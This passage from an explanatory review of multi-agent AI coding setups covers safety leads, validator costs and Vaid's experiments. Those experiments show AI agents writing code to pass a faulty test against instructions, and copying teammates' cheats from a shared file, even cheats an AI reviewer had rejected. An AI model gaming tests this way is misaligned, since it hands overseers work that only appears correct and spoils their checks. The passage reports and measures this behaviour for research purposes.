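Naming one coder as safety lead worked better, though results were uneven with two of the five models. The lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any file. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work. The table shows, in percentage points, how many more sepsis cases each arrangement found than the ordinary team, and how much of that advantage remains after adjusting statistically for testing, discovering and fixing.

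| Arrangement | Advantage | Advantage after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The adjustment removes most of the single agent's advantage and most of the lead's, which suggests that both help by getting an agent to test and repair the whole program. The document's advantage barely changes, so it seems to help by making the coders more cautious in their own modules.

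The evidence for this explanation has weaknesses. The researchers didn't assign testing and fixing at random, so these behaviours may accompany good results without causing them. The model that labelled the logs also had each run's outcome in advance, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them. On the recommender, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

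When agents hand off work through files, one reviewer can correctly approve `readings.csv` and another can correctly approve the program that reads it, but the report can still be wrong. One agent, the lead, has to run the whole chain and have permission to correct any part of it.

### Rejected work can still spread

Rejecting a bad file doesn't remove it from the workspace. Vaid's 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents and six models, tested what happens when other agents can still read it. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the faulty test or report the test. Before submitting, the agents could open a shared file that listed their teammates' code and labelled each piece accepted or rejected.

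Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When the shared file showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the file showed only honest work. In a separate experiment, adding a line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the rate from 96% to 68%. Most agents also copied a cheat that was labelled as rejected in the file.

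Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats in the shared file (34%) still went on to cheat.

That figure should be compared with an earlier experiment, in which 33% of agents cheated with an empty file after the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests is accepted. If the reviewed teams had the same instruction, seeing a rejected cheat may have added almost nothing to their cheating rate. The experiments that changed only the label are better evidence that rejection offers limited protection.

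A rejected cheat can still be useful to an agent because it shows code that passes the test. Labelling the cheat as accepted also makes it look permitted, which may be why warnings helped less once a cheat had been accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if it was labelled accepted. A note that an honest agent left above its own code in the shared file made almost no difference (78 of 84 agents cheated with the note, compared with 81 of 84 without it), so a caveat stored next to the work may have little effect.

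Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Among the other models, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again when they moved on to a new problem in the same conversation. The rate fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only their written notes, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem had an empty file.

These experiments concern deliberate rule-breaking. An honest mistake may spread differently, since it doesn't offer the next agent a way past a test. Still, Vaid's results are a reason to keep rejected files where other agents can't read them, as the MechMath Agent Team does with directory permissions. Agents who saw only honest work rarely cheated, though Vaid didn't test removing a cheat after it was rejected.

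### When a check is worth its cost

The first section's formula also gives a rough limit on what a validator should cost. A validator with no false alarms raises a stage's chance of being correct by p(1 − p)d. If the producer is right 95% of the time (p = 0.95) and the validator catches 45% of errors (d = 0.45), the gain is about 2.1 percentage points. If we ignore the cost of retries, the check is then worth its cost when an error costs at least 47 times as much as the check. If the producer is right only 65% of the time, the gain is about 10 points, and an error needs to cost only about 10 times as much as the check.

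By this measure, ADP-MA's plausibility check could easily be worthwhile, because it needs only one model call at the end of a long job. The plan critic wouldn't be worth having on easy database tasks even if it added no delay, because it lowered the pass rate. Khurana reports that it also raised the average time from 133 seconds to 357. Elsewhere the paper gives 70 seconds for what seems to be the same full system, so the size of the delay is uncertain.

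Shi and colleagues acknowledge that EviRepair needs more model calls, time and money than a single agent, but do not report how much more. They allowed each system up to five hours per flaw. A gain of 1.3 points with the strongest model may not justify a second team of agents for an ordinary bug, though it might for a flaw that attackers could exploit.

The delay a validator causes depends on its place in the pipeline as well as how long it takes. Cursor dropped its integrator because hundreds of agents had to wait for it. Separate validators can work in parallel, and later stages can begin while a check is running if the system can discard their work when the check fails. Files that many later stages read, such as the temperature readings, are the most worth checking before use, because an error there can spoil all of those stages' results.
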